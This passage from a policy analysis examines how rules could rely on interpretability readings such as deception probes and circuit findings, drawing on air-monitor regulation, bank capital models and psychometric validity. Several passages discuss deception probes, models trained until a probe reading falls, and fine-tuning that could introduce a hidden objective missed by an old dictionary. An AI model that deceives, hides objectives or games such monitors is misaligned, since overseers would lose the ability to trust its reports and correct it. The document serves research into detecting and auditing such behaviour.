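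Something like this happened with the Teledyne T640, a monitor that estimates particle mass from scattered light. The EPA approved it in 2016. Agencies found it cheap to maintain and very consistent, and the number in use grew from about 30 in 2017 to about 400 in 2023. But according to EPA (2024), it read about 20% higher than reference samplers beside it, and higher still in smoke. The EPA approved a correction in 2023 and then applied it to all stored data back to 2017, while keeping the original figures.

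The dispute continued after the correction. Georgia EPD (2026), the state's environmental regulator, compared corrected T640 data with reference measurements at 217 sites across the country and found that many monitors still read more than 10% high. It also tested a setting that controls humidity inside the instrument. From January to July 2025, a monitor set to the required 35% read 14.6% too high, while a similar one beside it, set to 5%, read 15.0% too low.

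AAPCA's *RFC 26002* (2026), a letter from an association of state and local air agencies, reports that agencies are discarding T640 data and moving to other instruments. They fear that the EPA could declare an area in breach because of the monitor used there, especially since the EPA tightened the annual limit to 9.0 in 2024. The EPA later asked a court to strike down that limit, but the court refused in June 2026 (Daly, 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump EPA bid to abandon rule restricting deadly soot*).

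The T640 had an approved design and a published manual, and it had passed a formal equivalence test, but its error became clear only after agencies ran it beside reference samplers in ordinary use. The EPA also sends portable reference samplers around the country as an independent check. The T640's bias was smaller when measured against these than against the agencies' own reference samplers, so even the reference method can give somewhat different results when different operators use it.

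Georgia EPD argues that a monitor should match the reference measurements from the agencies' own samplers, even if those samplers are biased. Most of the health studies behind the limit used data from such samplers. If the samplers read 10% low, the studies would have linked harm to figures that were 10% too low, and the EPA would have set the limit 10% too low. A more accurate monitor would then give readings above the limit in air that the limit was meant to allow. For the same reason, a threshold calibrated on one deception probe does not carry over to a better one. Whoever replaces the probe must also reset the threshold or work out a conversion.

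### Banks' own risk models

Bank regulation shows what can happen when a rule names a quantity and lets each company choose how to calculate it. Banks must hold capital, which is mostly shareholders' money that can absorb losses, in proportion to their *risk-weighted assets*, the total of their loans and investments with riskier ones counting for more. Under the international Basel II rules, large banks could use their own models to estimate the risk if their supervisors approved.

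The Basel Committee, which writes these international rules, measured how much the models' estimates differed in the credit-risk study of its *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013). In the study, 32 large banks assessed the same governments, banks and companies as borrowers. The committee then calculated how far each bank's capital ratio would move from 10% if the bank used typical risk estimates instead of its own. The change was within one percentage point for 22 banks, but as much as two points in either direction for some others.

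That is a larger difference than it may seem. The capital ratio is

$$\text{capital ratio} = \frac{\text{capital}}{\text{risk-weighted assets}}.$$

A bank with 10 units of capital has a capital ratio of 12% if its model puts its assets at 83 units, and 8% if its model puts the same assets at 125. The less cautious model therefore makes the bank look 50% better capitalized.

The banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier but disagreed on how risky each one was, particularly when the borrower was a government. The committee suggested that one reason was a lack of data, since such borrowers rarely default. Researchers who build deception probes face a similar shortage of confirmed examples. Two probes might rank transcripts in almost the same order and still put different numbers of them above a legal threshold.

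For its second *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* report on market risk in trading (2013), the Basel Committee gave 17 banks identical imaginary portfolios. For the two most diversified portfolios, the standard deviation of the capital requirements was between 24% and 30% of the mean. The committee also recalculated one common risk measure using the same number of years of data, the same method of scaling results up from one day to ten, and the same method of computing the percentile for every bank. This removed about a third of the variation. The rest came from differences in the profit-and-loss histories that banks had calculated for the portfolios.

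A rule that fixed only an SAE's dictionary size, sparsity and random seed might have a similar partial effect, because laboratories could still train their SAEs on different text.

In 2017 the committee put a limit on how much banks could gain from their models. Under this *output floor*, the risk-weighted assets that count are

$$\max(\text{model result},\ 0.725 \times \text{standard result}),$$

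where the standard result comes from a formula in the rules. Suppose that the standard result is 100 and two banks' models give 60 and 90. The floor raises the first to 72.5 and leaves the second at 90, so the gap shrinks from 30 to 17.5. The floor does not make the models agree, but it caps the advantage of an optimistic one.

A floor only does this if it is independent of the models. The trading study included some complex credit products that already had a floor, which participating banks calculated partly with other internal models. The floor varied between banks even more than the model results it was supposed to limit. So if a rule let developers skip some behavioural testing after a good internal reading, the minimum amount of testing should not depend on another reading from the developer's own tools.

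The committee didn't want complete uniformity either. It warned that banks could create additional financial instability if they all modelled risk the same way. A single official probe would carry a comparable risk, because every laboratory that used it would miss the same kinds of deception.

### How far the comparison holds

These cases show that a rule can work without a canonical quantity if it has a fixed procedure, a known margin of error and a test for alternative methods. But the particle limit also rests on health research that compared particle measurements with separate records of illness and death, so the measurements would be useful even if nobody could say exactly what a filter collects. No internal reading yet has such evidence. A fixed deception reading would be repeatable from the start, but it might be useless until someone showed that it predicted harm.

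A developer can also train a model, intentionally or not, until the reading falls. Air does not change in response to the instrument, and the T640 still read 20% high, so it is reasonable to expect at least that much error when the thing being measured can adapt.

A probe file works only on the model it was trained for, whereas the same sampler works in Los Angeles and Boston. A direction with 4,096 entries cannot be applied to a model whose activations have 8,192. A rule that covers several developers would therefore have to fix a recipe for making the probe, such as the labelled examples, the choice of layer and the training method. Each developer would use the recipe to make its own file, as sampler manufacturers work from the same drawings. Someone would have to test each file before relying on it, and a reading of 0.4 from one company's probe may not mean the same as 0.4 from another's.

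Models are easier to measure than air in one respect, because a laboratory can store a model's weights and test prompts and repeat the measurement years later. It can also run two probes on exactly the same activations. The EPA's comparison of slope, intercept and correlation would work here with little change. The transcripts would need to cover the whole range of readings and come from different settings, such as customer service, coding and long tasks with little supervision. Otherwise, a new probe might qualify on ordinary conversations, where both probes give readings close to zero, and then disagree with the reference in the cases that matter.

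### What a reference procedure has to fix

A *reference procedure* is a fully specified measurement method that a rule adopts as the definition of the quantity. For a measurement taken inside a model, the procedure would need to specify at least the following.

| Item | What to write down | What can go wrong if it is left open |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | A digital fingerprint of the weights, and their numerical precision | The company tests one copy and sells a compressed one |
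| Surrounding text | The system prompt and the formatting of the conversation | Hidden instructions alter the activations |
| Location | The layer, the point within it, and which tokens to read | Laboratories read different activations |
| Dictionary or probe | The exact file, its fingerprint, and the recipe that produced it | A retrained SAE has different latents |
| Input data | Every prompt, and whether the model writes its own answers | A laboratory chooses prompts that give low readings |
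| Summary | How to combine the readings from many tokens and prompts | Laboratories get different totals from the same readings |
| Threshold | The value, and how to treat results within the margin of error | A borderline result has no agreed meaning |
| Software | The versions, the type of hardware and any random seeds | Small numerical differences change a borderline result |
| Failed runs | How many may be missing, and what to assume about them | A laboratory drops inconvenient prompts |

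It is easy to forget to specify how a probe's readings are summarized. If a probe reads 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.2 on four tokens and a model must score below 0.5 to pass, the model passes on the average (0.35) but fails on the maximum (0.9). An average suits a property that is present throughout an answer, while a maximum suits one that appears in a single phrase. But a maximum tends to rise with the number of tokens, so a developer could lower it by making the model's answers shorter.

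The choice of input data involves a trade-off between repeatability and similarity to real use. If every laboratory feeds the model the same finished transcripts, the readings are almost exactly repeatable. But the model didn't write all of the text in those transcripts, and its internal state when reading a deceptive answer may differ from its state when writing one. If the model writes its own answers, the readings are closer to real use, but the text varies from run to run, so the procedure has to specify how many answers to collect and how to report the variation. A laboratory could do both, using the fixed transcripts to check its equipment and the model's own answers for the finding.

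The particle rules suggest how strictly a standard should specify each part of a procedure. They specify the exact design of the inlet because its shape affects which particles get in, and they set performance requirements for most other parts. A standard for a probe should likewise specify the exact file, layer and summary, because these affect the reading. It could let the laboratory choose the software that loads the model, provided that the software reproduces a set of published readings to within a stated tolerance.

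The margin of error should come from having several laboratories carry out the whole procedure on the same model without seeing one another's results. A developer's own repeated runs would not reveal any mistake the developer makes every time.

### What to repeat after the model changes

Developers often change their models, sometimes by *fine-tuning*, which means training a finished model further on new examples. This changes the weights, so the fingerprint in the reference procedure no longer matches and the old reading no longer applies. Whether the old dictionary or probe can still be used to take a new reading is an open question.

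There is fairly encouraging evidence that a dictionary can still work after the model undergoes ordinary fine-tuning. In 2024, Connor Kissane, Neel Nanda and colleagues took SAEs trained on base models, which have only learned to predict text, and applied them to the versions fine-tuned for chat. The SAEs reconstructed the chat models' activations well for Mistral 7B and a small Qwen model, but not for the first version of Gemma 2B. Google DeepMind's "Gemma Scope" later found that base-model SAEs transferred well to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Because the transfer failed for one of the few models tested, a dictionary should be checked each time the model is fine-tuned.

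Good reconstruction is also weaker evidence than a rule would need. The reconstruction score is an average over ordinary text, so a named latent could stop working after an update and barely change it. Ghosh and colleagues also found that SAEs can reconstruct about equally well while sharing few latents. The old dictionary has no latent for anything the model first learned during fine-tuning, so if fine-tuning introduced a hidden objective, an inspector using that dictionary could easily miss it.

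For a probe, a little algebra shows what to check. A typical probe computes a score from an activation $\mathbf{x}$ with a learned direction $\mathbf{w}$ and offset $c$. If fine-tuning moves the activation by $\boldsymbol{\delta}$, the score changes from $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} + c$ to

$$\mathbf{w}\cdot(\mathbf{x}+\boldsymbol{\delta}) + c = (\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} + c) + \mathbf{w}\cdot\boldsymbol{\delta}.$$

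Only the part of the change in activations along the probe's direction, $\mathbf{w}$, affects the score. Suppose $\mathbf{w}$ has length 1, the activations have length 10, and fine-tuning moves each of them by 1. The score stays the same if the movement is at right angles to $\mathbf{w}$, but rises by 1 if it is along $\mathbf{w}$. That could be enough to cross the threshold, even though the activations moved by only a tenth of their length. Similar activations before and after an update therefore don't prove that the probe still works.

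A score may change after a model update because the probe has failed or because the model has become more or less deceptive. To tell the difference, a laboratory needs labelled examples that were not used to train the probe. It can run the updated model on them and check whether the probe still separates deceptive transcripts from honest ones, and whether the old threshold still gives about the same rates of misses and false alarms.

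The air rules offer a model for organising these checks. A manufacturer must report any intended change to an approved monitor before making it, including changes to the operating instructions, and state whether it expects the change to affect performance. Within 90 days the EPA must respond. It can keep the approval, issue a new one, refuse to extend it to the changed monitor, or ask for more information or tests. A rule for AI models could sort changes in a similar way:

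- After a change to the system prompt or other surrounding text, the developer repeats the reading with the same file.
- After fine-tuning or compression, the developer first tests the old file on the labelled examples. If it passes, the developer repeats the reading. If it fails, the developer makes a new file from the recipe and sets a new threshold.
- For a newly trained model, the developer starts again with the recipe, even if the product keeps its name.

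Ninety days would be too slow for companies that update their models every few weeks, and would give them a reason to describe large changes as small ones. It would be better to let a minor update go ahead once the automated checks pass, and to send the results to the regulator at the same time. These checks still cannot show that fine-tuning introduced nothing new, because they test only for what the old examples cover.

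### The cost of freezing an early method

A fixed procedure becomes harder to replace the longer people use it. The EPA introduced the PM2.5 reference method in July 1997, in the same set of rules as its *Revised Requirements for Designation of Reference and Equivalent Methods for PM2.5* (1997). Almost thirty years later, manufacturers still have to show that their hourly monitors agree with measurements made by weighing a filter. Under the monitoring rules, the EPA will ordinarily adopt a new reference method only if it is "substantially superior" to the old one. The agency must also consider the cost to state and local agencies and the disruption to their monitoring. If it replaces the reference method, it cancels the approval of every equivalent method tested against the old one.

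Because of this caution, researchers can compare concentrations of particles in air across decades, and the legal limit still refers to roughly the same quantity as the health studies. If a more accurate instrument broke this link, the limit might protect people less well.

There is much less to preserve in interpretability. No long series of deception readings exists, and no body of health studies depends on one. The tools also change quickly. A law that specified the SAEs of 2023 would require a type that researchers have since modified several times, and parameter decomposition may replace SAEs altogether for some purposes. Developers would have to keep paying for the old measurement, and their staff would spend time improving a legally required number instead of developing better tools.

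Leaving the method open also causes problems, as the bank studies show. A sensible compromise is to put the duty to follow a reference procedure in the law and the procedure itself in a document that the regulator can revise. The document would lapse on a fixed date unless renewed. When a new method arrives, laboratories can run both on the same stored models for a while and publish how the readings relate. This would cost far less than running two sets of air monitors, but developers would have to keep old weights and probe files and let the regulator use them.

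## Checking that two analysts reach the same finding

A reference procedure settles which reading counts in law, but not whether another competent analyst using other reasonable settings would have reached the same conclusion about the model. If many analysts would not, a developer can follow the procedure exactly and still file a statement that another laboratory contradicts.

Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, describe two peer-reviewed papers, from 2023 and 2024, that reached contradictory conclusions about the mechanism behind the same behaviour. In 2025 a third paper found that both were partly right, and that differences in experimental method had made their results impossible to compare. In 2024, a regulator who received one paper from a developer and the other from a critic would have had no good way to choose between them.

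### Flip rate and modal share

A regulator can put a number on this kind of disagreement. A *specification* is one complete set of the analytic choices in a study, such as the metric, the threshold and the random seed. Suppose that $N$ specifications each give one finding, and that $n_c$ of them give finding $c$. The *modal share* is the share that give the most common finding:

$$\pi^* = \max_c \frac{n_c}{N}.$$

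The *flip rate* is the probability that two different specifications, drawn at random, give different findings:

$$F = 1 - \sum_c \frac{n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)}.$$

Suppose ten analysts look for the layers a model uses for a task. Seven name the late layers, two name the middle layers and one names the early layers. Ten analysts form 45 pairs. The seven form 21 agreeing pairs and the two form one, so the other 23 pairs disagree. The flip rate, which is the share of pairs that disagree, is 23/45, or 0.51. The modal share, which is the share of analysts who gave the most common answer, is 0.70. If the regulator allows at most 0.20 dissent, the finding needs a modal share of at least 0.80, so it fails.

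If the developer files the most common finding, an analyst chosen at random from the ten would contradict it 30% of the time. If it runs one analysis and files the result, a second analyst would contradict it 51% of the time. Most developers would be in the second position because they would not know which finding was most common.

Ten analysts are also too few to measure agreement precisely. If they are a random sample of competent analysts, a split of seven to three is compatible with about 35% to 93% of all such analysts siding with the seven. To be 95% confident that more than 80% of analysts would agree, a regulator would need a unanimous sample of 14.

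### A test with 15,840 specifications

In August 2026 a researcher published a test of whether circuits could support the technical documentation that Annex IV of the EU's AI Act requires. In the scenario, two competent analysts study the same system with the same software but choose different, defensible settings. The system was GPT-2 Small, and its task was to finish a sentence with "Mary" and not "John".

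The researcher varied seven choices, including the metric, the way of switching off the rest of the model, and the random seed. Every option came from a published implementation, and combining them gave 15,840 specifications. The researcher registered the design and the pass marks before running anything, so nobody could pick the settings afterwards to exaggerate the disagreement.

Fixed code then turned each circuit into a structured statement for the documentation, using properties such as the circuit's size and the band of layers it occupied. The same circuit always produced the same statement, so differences in wording could not cause a flip.

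Only 7,561 specifications produced a statement. Among these, the flip rate was 73.2%, and the two most common statements contradicted each other. Even the most common statement came from only 41.1% of these specifications, so a regulator who accepted it would have to tolerate disagreement from the other 59%. The median overlap between two circuits was only 4%, measured as the edges (connections between two components) they share divided by all the edges in either.

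The other 8,279 specifications do not count towards the flip rate, but they matter for absence claims. Some failed simply because one of the software's seven discovery objectives does not run on this task. GPT-2 Small does perform the task, so an analyst who got nothing usable could not conclude that the model had no mechanism for it. If a rule accepted an empty search as proof of absence, more than half of these specifications would have led to a false conclusion.

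Standardising the metric, the most influential choice, only lowered the flip rate to 59.4%. Circuit size mattered more, although it resulted from the other settings and was not one of the seven choices. When the researcher removed size from the statement and compared only circuits of equal size, the flip rate fell to 27.1%.

Results for each size show what lies behind that average. The last column comes from random circuits with the same number of edges.

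| Edges in the circuit | Specifications | Flip rate, discovered circuits | Flip rate, random circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45% | 73% |
| 20 | 489 | 34% | 66% |
| 50 | 519 | 46% | 73% |
| 100 | 242 | 58% | 66% |
| 200 | 199 | 51% | 64% |
| 500 | 236 | 43% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 380 | 51% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 312 | 57% | 0% |
| 5,000 | 625 | 0% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

Up to 200 edges, the discovered circuits led to more consistent statements than random circuits of the same size. This is the best result for circuit discovery because it shows that the methods detected something real about the model. From 500 to 2,000 edges, the random circuits led to more consistent statements, presumably because a large random circuit always spreads across the whole network and so always gets the same description.

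Every circuit with 5,000 or more edges gets the same statement, whether an algorithm found it or it was chosen at random. Agreement at those sizes is therefore not evidence about the model, but it lowers the average flip rate. Without the two largest sizes, the flip rate for circuits of equal size is about 45%.

The 73.2% figure has weaknesses. A third of the circuits had only ten edges, and the smallest circuits were right on only about half the examples, no better than guessing between "Mary" and "John", so a careful analyst would not file them. On the other hand, the software did not include every published method, and adding more could increase disagreement.

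The study also covers one small model and one task, and the researcher is unsure whether the flip rate would rise or fall in a larger model. When the paper appeared, a replication on Pythia-160M with 924 combinations of settings had a registered plan but no results, and a second task was still being designed.

### The filability protocol

The researcher calls a claim *filable* if enough specifications support it, and proposes a five-step test:

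1. The developer lists the choices that a competent analyst could defend, with a citation for each option.
2. It publishes fixed code that turns a circuit into a claim. A language model may not do this step.
3. It runs the specifications and calculates the modal share and the flip rate.
4. The claim is filable at tolerance $\alpha$ if $\pi^* \geq 1-\alpha$.
5. The developer reports both figures, how many runs failed under each option, and separate results for groups such as circuits of equal size.

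This method would appeal to a regulator because nobody has to decide which metric or threshold is correct. The extra calculation also takes little computation compared with finding the circuits. A standards body could apply the same steps to SAE latents or probes, where the analyst's choices include the dictionary size for SAEs and the labelled examples for probes.

But the result depends on the list in step 1, which the developer writes. Suppose 100 specifications split 60 to 40. The developer could add 100 slight variations of settings that favour the first finding. The split would become 160 to 40, and the modal share would rise from 0.60 to 0.80 without any new evidence. The regulator or a standards body should therefore write the list and decide how much weight each option gets.

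The protocol also lacks a comparison with random circuits, which the study itself shows is necessary. A claim such as "The model uses components in many layers" would pass at almost any tolerance and would be just as stable for a random circuit. A sixth step could require the developer to run the same code on random circuits of equal size and show that they support the claim less often.

### Why disagreement can be fundamental

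Some disagreement between analysts comes from sampling error, which more examples can reduce. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) argue that researchers should treat circuit discovery as statistical estimation and report the variance of their results.

Other disagreements come from asking slightly different questions. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit paper, reports that changing how analysts switch off components can reverse the ranking of circuit-discovery methods. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, for example, Yavuz (2026) studied a small Qwen model that answered questions about capital cities. Setting 12 chosen neurons to zero lowered the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, but replacing their values with those from other capital questions had almost no effect. One analyst could correctly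 report that the neurons matter for the answer, and another that they carry nothing specific to the question.

A third kind of disagreement would remain even with unlimited data and an agreed method, because the model really does contain more than one answer. A very small network shows how. It receives two inputs, $a$ and $b$, each 0 or 1, and has to say whether exactly one of them is 1, a function called XOR. It has four hidden units:

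$$h_1 = \max(0,\,a+b) \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\,a+b-1)$$

$$h_3 = \max(0,\,a-b) \qquad h_4 = \max(0,\,b-a)$$

The network adds them up as $y = h_1 - 2h_2 + h_3 + h_4$ and answers yes if $y$ is above 0.5.

| $a$ | $b$ | Whole network | Only $h_1$ and $h_2$ | Only $h_3$ and $h_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both pairs of units give the right answer for every possible input, and they have no unit in common. Two analysts could therefore report different pairs and both be right. Testing which pair the network needs doesn't settle which one to report, because the network still answers correctly whichever pair is removed.

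Even analysts who agree on the first pair can describe it in different ways that fit the same numbers. One might say that it checks for "at least one, but not both", and another that it counts the ones and subtracts two if there are two, as a computer does when it adds two binary digits and carries.

This example is contrived, but researchers have found the same thing in trained networks. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work that listed every candidate explanation for small networks that had learned functions like XOR. Many circuits reproduced the behaviour without error, and many of those had several valid interpretations. The number of explanations grew rapidly with network size.

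Nobody can list every candidate in a language model, so researchers look for counterexamples. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for a circuit for the "Mary and John" task, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the same edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared 96, and each performed the task perfectly with the rest of the model switched off. This 4.1% overlap is about the same as the median in the August study, even though nobody in that study had tried to make the circuits differ.

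Whether GPT-2 uses both circuits in normal operation is less clear. When Chen and colleagues removed the first circuit and kept everything else, including 93% of the second circuit's edges, accuracy fell to 46%. The second circuit can do the task alone, but its remaining edges could not do so within the damaged model. So the search may have found one circuit that the model relies on and another that works only in isolation. Either way, perfect accuracy was not enough to single out one circuit.

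Yavuz avoided the search problem by testing every subset of a small group. The models answered questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", where the right answer is Scar. Yavuz replaced the activations of 12 chosen neurons with those from the simpler question of who the main character is. In 28 of 32 cases across three small models, this made the model prefer the intermediate answer, here Simba, while replacing 12 random neurons never had that effect.

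Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model's confidence in its original answer was lower, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was higher. Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the data, so this pattern needs confirmation. If it holds, analysts will find it easier to agree about a model's high-confidence behaviour than about borderline cases.

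### Whether different circuits are one mechanism

However, two circuits with different edges may be partial maps of the same mechanism. If so, the analysts disagree much less than it appears from their lists of edges.

Makou and colleagues make the best case for this. They used a copying task in which a model sees six words, then ten unrelated words, then the first five words again, and has to produce the sixth. They drew the words from four frequency bands, plus a mixed control, and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models. The circuits for rare and common words looked different. In the largest model, circuits from different bands shared about 37% of their edges.

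Makou and colleagues tested whether rare words have their own mechanism by adding the edges specific to one word-frequency band to the core that all the circuits shared. If rare words had their own mechanism, the edges found only in their circuit should help mostly with rare words, but edges specific to one band helped with the other bands 81% to 97% as much as with their own. In all but the smallest model, the edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions were enough to recover nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy. The model also still copied the right word when the researchers swapped activations between prompts with rare words and prompts with common words.

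They then checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small networks to either copy from the prompt or look up a memorised answer, depending on the first token. The circuits for these two rules overlapped by only 21%, and edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. So the tests can distinguish between two mechanisms, at least when researchers have built the mechanisms to be separate.

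The author of the August study anticipated the reply and checked whether the circuits there were interchangeable. Two circuits agreed on whether an example was right or wrong 60% of the time. That sounds respectable, but two circuits that are each right 72% of the time, on unrelated examples, also agree about 60% of the time:

$$0.72^2 + 0.28^2 \approx 0.60.$$

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. With $p_o$ as the observed agreement and $p_e$ as the agreement expected by chance,

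$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The circuits scored 0.015, and no higher than 0.047 at any single size. The researcher concludes that they were not one mechanism in different words.

The same correction weakens one of the arguments on the other side. Makou and colleagues report that pairs of circuits in the four larger models agreed on 78% to 93% of examples. But those circuits were right on about 88% to 96% of examples, so they would agree on roughly 79% to 92% by chance. Their case therefore depends on the experiments with added edges and swapped activations, which the correction does not affect.

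Both studies may well be right, because they varied different things. Makou and colleagues used the same discovery method, metric and rule for choosing the threshold throughout, and mainly changed the words. The August study changed the analytic choices and included circuits that barely performed the task. Circuits found by one careful procedure can be interchangeable even if circuits found by different procedures are not.

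For a drafter, the wording of the claim therefore matters as much as the method. Two analysts who have found the same mechanism can still disagree on claims such as "The mechanism consists of these edges" or "It lies in layers 9 to 11." The claim "The model copies the word that followed the earlier occurrence" is more likely to hold for both of their circuits. To test it, the second analyst should run the first analyst's circuit on new examples, not just count the edges the two circuits share.

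The procedure must also specify how to run a circuit. Analysts often keep every outgoing connection of a selected component, including those the algorithm did not select. For the shared core in the largest Pythia model, this raised accuracy by 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. Two laboratories testing the same circuit could therefore disagree about whether it explains any of the model's behavior.

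### Reporting only the stable part

An analyst can also run many specifications and report only what they have in common. *CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) applies up to 25 combinations of thresholds for discarding edges to one map of a model's connections, and keeps only the edges that survive every combination. On Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the resulting circuits were about 40 times smaller than the set of all edges that survived at least once.

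These small circuits still had a substantial effect. When Parekh copied their activations from one prompt into another, the answer shifted 57% as far as it did when every component in the larger set was copied. Copying an equal number of random components shifted it 20% as far. The calculation added about 5% to the running time. But analysts choose more than the thresholds. All the circuits came from the same underlying map, so a different metric or a retrained tool could still give a different core. The prompts were also short factual questions, far simpler than anything a rule about deception would cover.

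*Certified Circuits* (2026) addresses a different choice, which examples to use. It runs a discovery algorithm on many random samples of the data and mathematically guarantees that the result is stable. Such a guarantee covers only the variation that the sampling represents.

Like pooled SAE dictionaries, both methods discard weak and unstable findings, so they suit claims that something is present better than absence claims.

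### What an interlaboratory trial would look like

Other fields test agreement by sending the same samples to many laboratories. ISO 5725, the international standard on the accuracy of measurement methods, distinguishes two kinds of variation. *Repeatability* concerns results from one laboratory, with the same method, operator and equipment, over a short time. *Reproducibility* concerns results from different laboratories that use the same method on identical samples. If $s_r$ is the standard deviation within a laboratory and $s_L$ is the standard deviation between laboratories, then

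$$s_R^2 = s_L^2 + s_r^2,$$

and two laboratories' results should differ by less than about $2.8\,s_R$ in 95% of cases.

Suppose a deception probe has $s_r = 0.02$ and $s_L = 0.06$. Then $s_R$ is about 0.063, and two laboratories can easily differ by up to 0.18. With a pass mark of 0.50, one could report 0.42 and the other 0.55 without either making a mistake. A developer that only repeated its own measurement would see differences of up to about 0.06 and think the probe three times as precise as it is.

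A trial under ISO 5725 gives every laboratory the same written method. It shows whether the method is clear and complete, but not whether a different method would have led to another conclusion, which is what the August study measured. A trial for internal evidence should test both, and could run as follows:

- An organiser recruits at least eight laboratories, which is about the usual minimum in other fields, and includes some with no ties to the developers.
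- It sends each of them the same ten models under code names. Half have a planted behaviour, and the other half are similar models without it. The 56 models built for AuditBench would be a good starting point.
- In the first round, every laboratory follows the reference procedure twice on each model, with fresh random seeds wherever the procedure allows them.
- In the second round, the laboratories receive only the claim, such as "This model conceals an objective", and choose their own methods.
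- Nobody sees another laboratory's results until all of them have reported. A search that finds nothing and a run that fails count as separate outcomes.

The organiser would calculate $s_r$ and $s_R$ for numerical readings, and the flip rate and modal share for findings. It knows which models have the planted behaviour, so it could also count misses and false alarms. These counts matter because eight laboratories can agree on a wrong finding.

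For small models, this check would take a modest amount of GPU time. Makou and colleagues used about 736 GPU hours for 75 circuits, or roughly ten hours each. At that rate, the first round of 160 runs would take about 1,600 hours. The largest commercial models would need far more, and their developers would have to give eight outside laboratories access to the activations.

If the laboratories disagree in the first round, the procedure is too loose to put into any rule. If they agree in the first round but not in the second, a rule can refer to the reading that procedure produces, but it should not present the reading as a fact about the model's mechanism. A claim that holds up in both rounds no longer depends on who did the analysis. Lan and colleagues would still want outsiders to be able to challenge it, because interpretability findings can quickly lose acceptance.

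## Checking that a feature means what its label says

A finding can pass both rounds of such a trial and still be mislabeled. Suppose every laboratory finds a latent that is active when a model lies in a set of test stories, and labels it "deception". If the latent responds to fiction instead, they have all made the same mistake, and the latent will be inactive when the model lies to a customer about a refund.

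Psychologists have worked on this problem for decades because they also name things that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence and anxiety. They use the term *construct validity* for how well a measurement captures the concept it is named after.

### Four views of validity

Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl made the term "construct validity" standard in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). They proposed that when an attribute has no perfect yardstick, researchers write down a theory of how it relates to things people can observe, and then check the theory's predictions. A theory of anxiety might predict that scores rise before surgery and fall after a sedative. A theory of a deception latent might predict that it is active when a model denies something it admits elsewhere, and inactive when the model is honestly mistaken. If a prediction fails, either the measurement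 or the theory is wrong, and the failure alone doesn't show which.

In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske turned this into a practical test. They wanted *convergent* evidence, meaning that different methods of measuring one attribute agree, and *discriminant* evidence, meaning that the measurement does not agree too well with measurements of other attributes. Here are some invented correlations for a deception probe:

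| Deception probe compared with | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Human ratings of deception | 0.55 |
| Human ratings of fiction | 0.50 |
| A fiction probe built from the same prompts | 0.80 |

If a developer published only the first row, the probe would seem reasonable. The second row shows that the probe tracks fiction almost as well as it tracks deception. The third row suggests that much of the probe's reading comes from how the laboratory builds probes.

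Samuel Messick, of the Educational Testing Service, argued in 1989 that validity belongs to a particular interpretation and use of a score, not to the test itself. On this view, a latent could be valid for choosing which transcripts a person should read but invalid for certifying a model. Messick also said that a test can fail by leaving out part of the concept or by responding to something else as well, and a deception latent could fail in both ways.

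Denny Borsboom and colleagues argued in *The Concept of Validity* (2004) that theories of test validity had become too complicated. They proposed that a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Prediction isn't enough, since children's shoe sizes predict how well they read but don't measure reading ability.

If deception features are not canonical, so that no single thing in a model corresponds to deception, then no reading is a valid measurement of deception in Borsboom's sense, however well it predicts lies. Messick's view would still allow a regulator to use a probe reading for a stated purpose, such as triggering further tests. But a rule that includes the claim "the model has no deception feature" has to meet Borsboom's stricter standard.

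### Factor rotation

Psychologists also met a mathematical version of the canonical-feature problem long before interpretability researchers did. In 1904 Charles Spearman explained the correlations between schoolchildren's marks in different subjects with one general ability. In the 1930s Louis Thurstone argued for several separate abilities. Both used *factor analysis*, which explains many test scores with a few unobserved factors. If $\mathbf{s}$ holds a person's factor scores, the predicted test scores are

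$$\mathbf{t} = \Lambda\,\mathbf{s},$$

where $\Lambda$ is a table of *loadings* that gives the effect of each factor on each test. Now take any rotation $R$ and its inverse:

$$\Lambda\,\mathbf{s} = (\Lambda R)(R^{-1}\mathbf{s}).$$

The loadings and the factor scores have both changed, but every prediction is the same. This invented example rotates two factors by 45 degrees:

| Test | Verbal | Spatial | General | Spatial lean |
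|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.71 | −0.42 |
| Reading | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.57 | −0.42 |
| Paper folding | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Map reading | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.71 | 0.42 |

If the factors are uncorrelated and each has a variance of one, the first pair of factors implies a correlation between vocabulary and reading of $0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.58$. The second pair gives $0.71 \times 0.57 + 0.42 \times 0.42$, which is also 0.58 after rounding. The two pairs of factors also imply the same correlation for every other pair of tests.

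Suppose a person has a verbal score of 1 and a spatial score of 0. One psychologist would report high verbal ability and average spatial ability, while another would report a general ability of 0.71 with a lean of 0.71 away from spatial tasks. Both reports predict a vocabulary score of 0.8. Giving the same four tests to more people would never show which psychologist was right.

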